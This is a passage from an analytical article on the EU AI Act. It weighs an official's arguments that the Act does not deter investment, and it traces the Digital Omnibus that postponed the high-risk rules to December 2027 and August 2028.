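Sioli blamed Europe's lag mainly on fragmented markets. Employment rules and capital markets still differ between the 27 member states, which makes it harder for companies to grow, so the largest online platforms are American. Those platforms already had the cloud computing and data needed to train AI models. The timing supports her, at least on the AI Act, because American platforms were dominant long before the Act entered into force in 2024. Earlier EU laws may still have contributed. In his September speech, Draghi said that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European firms compared with American ones, according to the European Commission's transcript. Even if Sioli is right about why Europe fell behind, new rules could still make it harder to catch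 up.

She also argued that without the AI Act, Europe might have had "27 AI Acts". This is a good reason to have an EU law, and it is strongest for GPAI models, which the AI Office supervises for the whole Union. It is weaker for high-risk systems, because national authorities do much of the supervising and most member states had not made clear by September 2025 which authority would be responsible. Standerski feared that countries would implement the single Act "in 27 different ways". A postponed EU law would still be one law, so the argument has no bearing on when the high-risk rules should start.

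Sioli estimated that the Act leaves 90% of the AI market unregulated, but she did not explain how she arrived at the figure. Even if it is right, the regulated 10% may matter a lot. Health care is one of the sectors where she most wanted Europe to adopt AI, and Draghi named health as an area where the high-risk rules could do harm.

As evidence, Sioli most often cited the response to the Commission's plan for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training advanced models. She said the Commission had received "more than 76" expressions of interest. Regnier had given the figure as 76, from 16 member states. To Sioli, the response showed that investors understood the Act's impact and were willing to invest anyway.

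The response counts against the strongest version of the critics' case, that regulation scares investors away from European AI altogether, but it cannot show that regulation has no deterrent effect. An expression of interest commits a company to little, and Sioli herself said the "real call" for gigafactories was still to come. The projects would also receive public money, and the Commission wanted only four or five, so companies had a reason to come forward early. Many were energy, telecoms or retail companies. Running a computing centre does not in itself make a company a GPAI provider or a seller of high-risk systems, so the AI Act might barely affect some of these investors.

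As another sign of demand, Sioli said the EU's existing AI factories, which offer time on public supercomputers, were completely full. This evidence has a similar weakness. Universities, start-ups and small firms use the factories for free, so full use is not a good measure of willingness to invest.

A better test would compare investment in similar AI businesses inside and outside the Act's scope, or investment before and after its rules apply. Neither Sioli nor the chief executives offered such a comparison. The chief executives wrote that a postponement would send investors "a strong signal" but gave no figures for how much investment the Act was deterring.

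### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Euronews (2025) reported that experts and MEPs regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year before.

The proposal resembled Poland's conditional approach. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would apply in December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028, unless the Commission decided that the standards and other tools were ready sooner. Companies would then get six months' notice for stand-alone systems and a year for products. Caroli, who interviewed Sioli, wrote in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that this gave companies an incentive to delay the standards, since early standards would bring the rules forward. Standerski had seen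 the same risk in June.

The European Parliament's notice of Sioli's presentation to MEPs on 4 February 2026 mentions her overview of the proposal and a discussion but none of her arguments.

The member states and Parliament accepted the delay but dropped the condition. The Council chose fixed dates in March 2026, and Parliament's committees took the same position five days later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Arba Kokalari, one of the MEPs leading the negotiations, openly called the result "stop-the-clock" in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Fixed dates remove the reward for slow work on standards, but the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, which could bring the original problem back.

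The two institutions reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, as Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) reports. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The new timetable looks like this:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI duties for new models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
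| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Besides changing the dates, the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that products whose AI features only assist the user do not automatically count as high-risk, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. It also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. With some exceptions, it made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the developer of the underlying GPAI model. This last change moves some supervision from national authorities to Brussels, which somewhat strengthens Sioli's earlier argument about having one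 law instead of 27.

The chief executives had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. The high-risk rules were delayed by 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for products, but the rules for GPAI models became enforceable on schedule, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.
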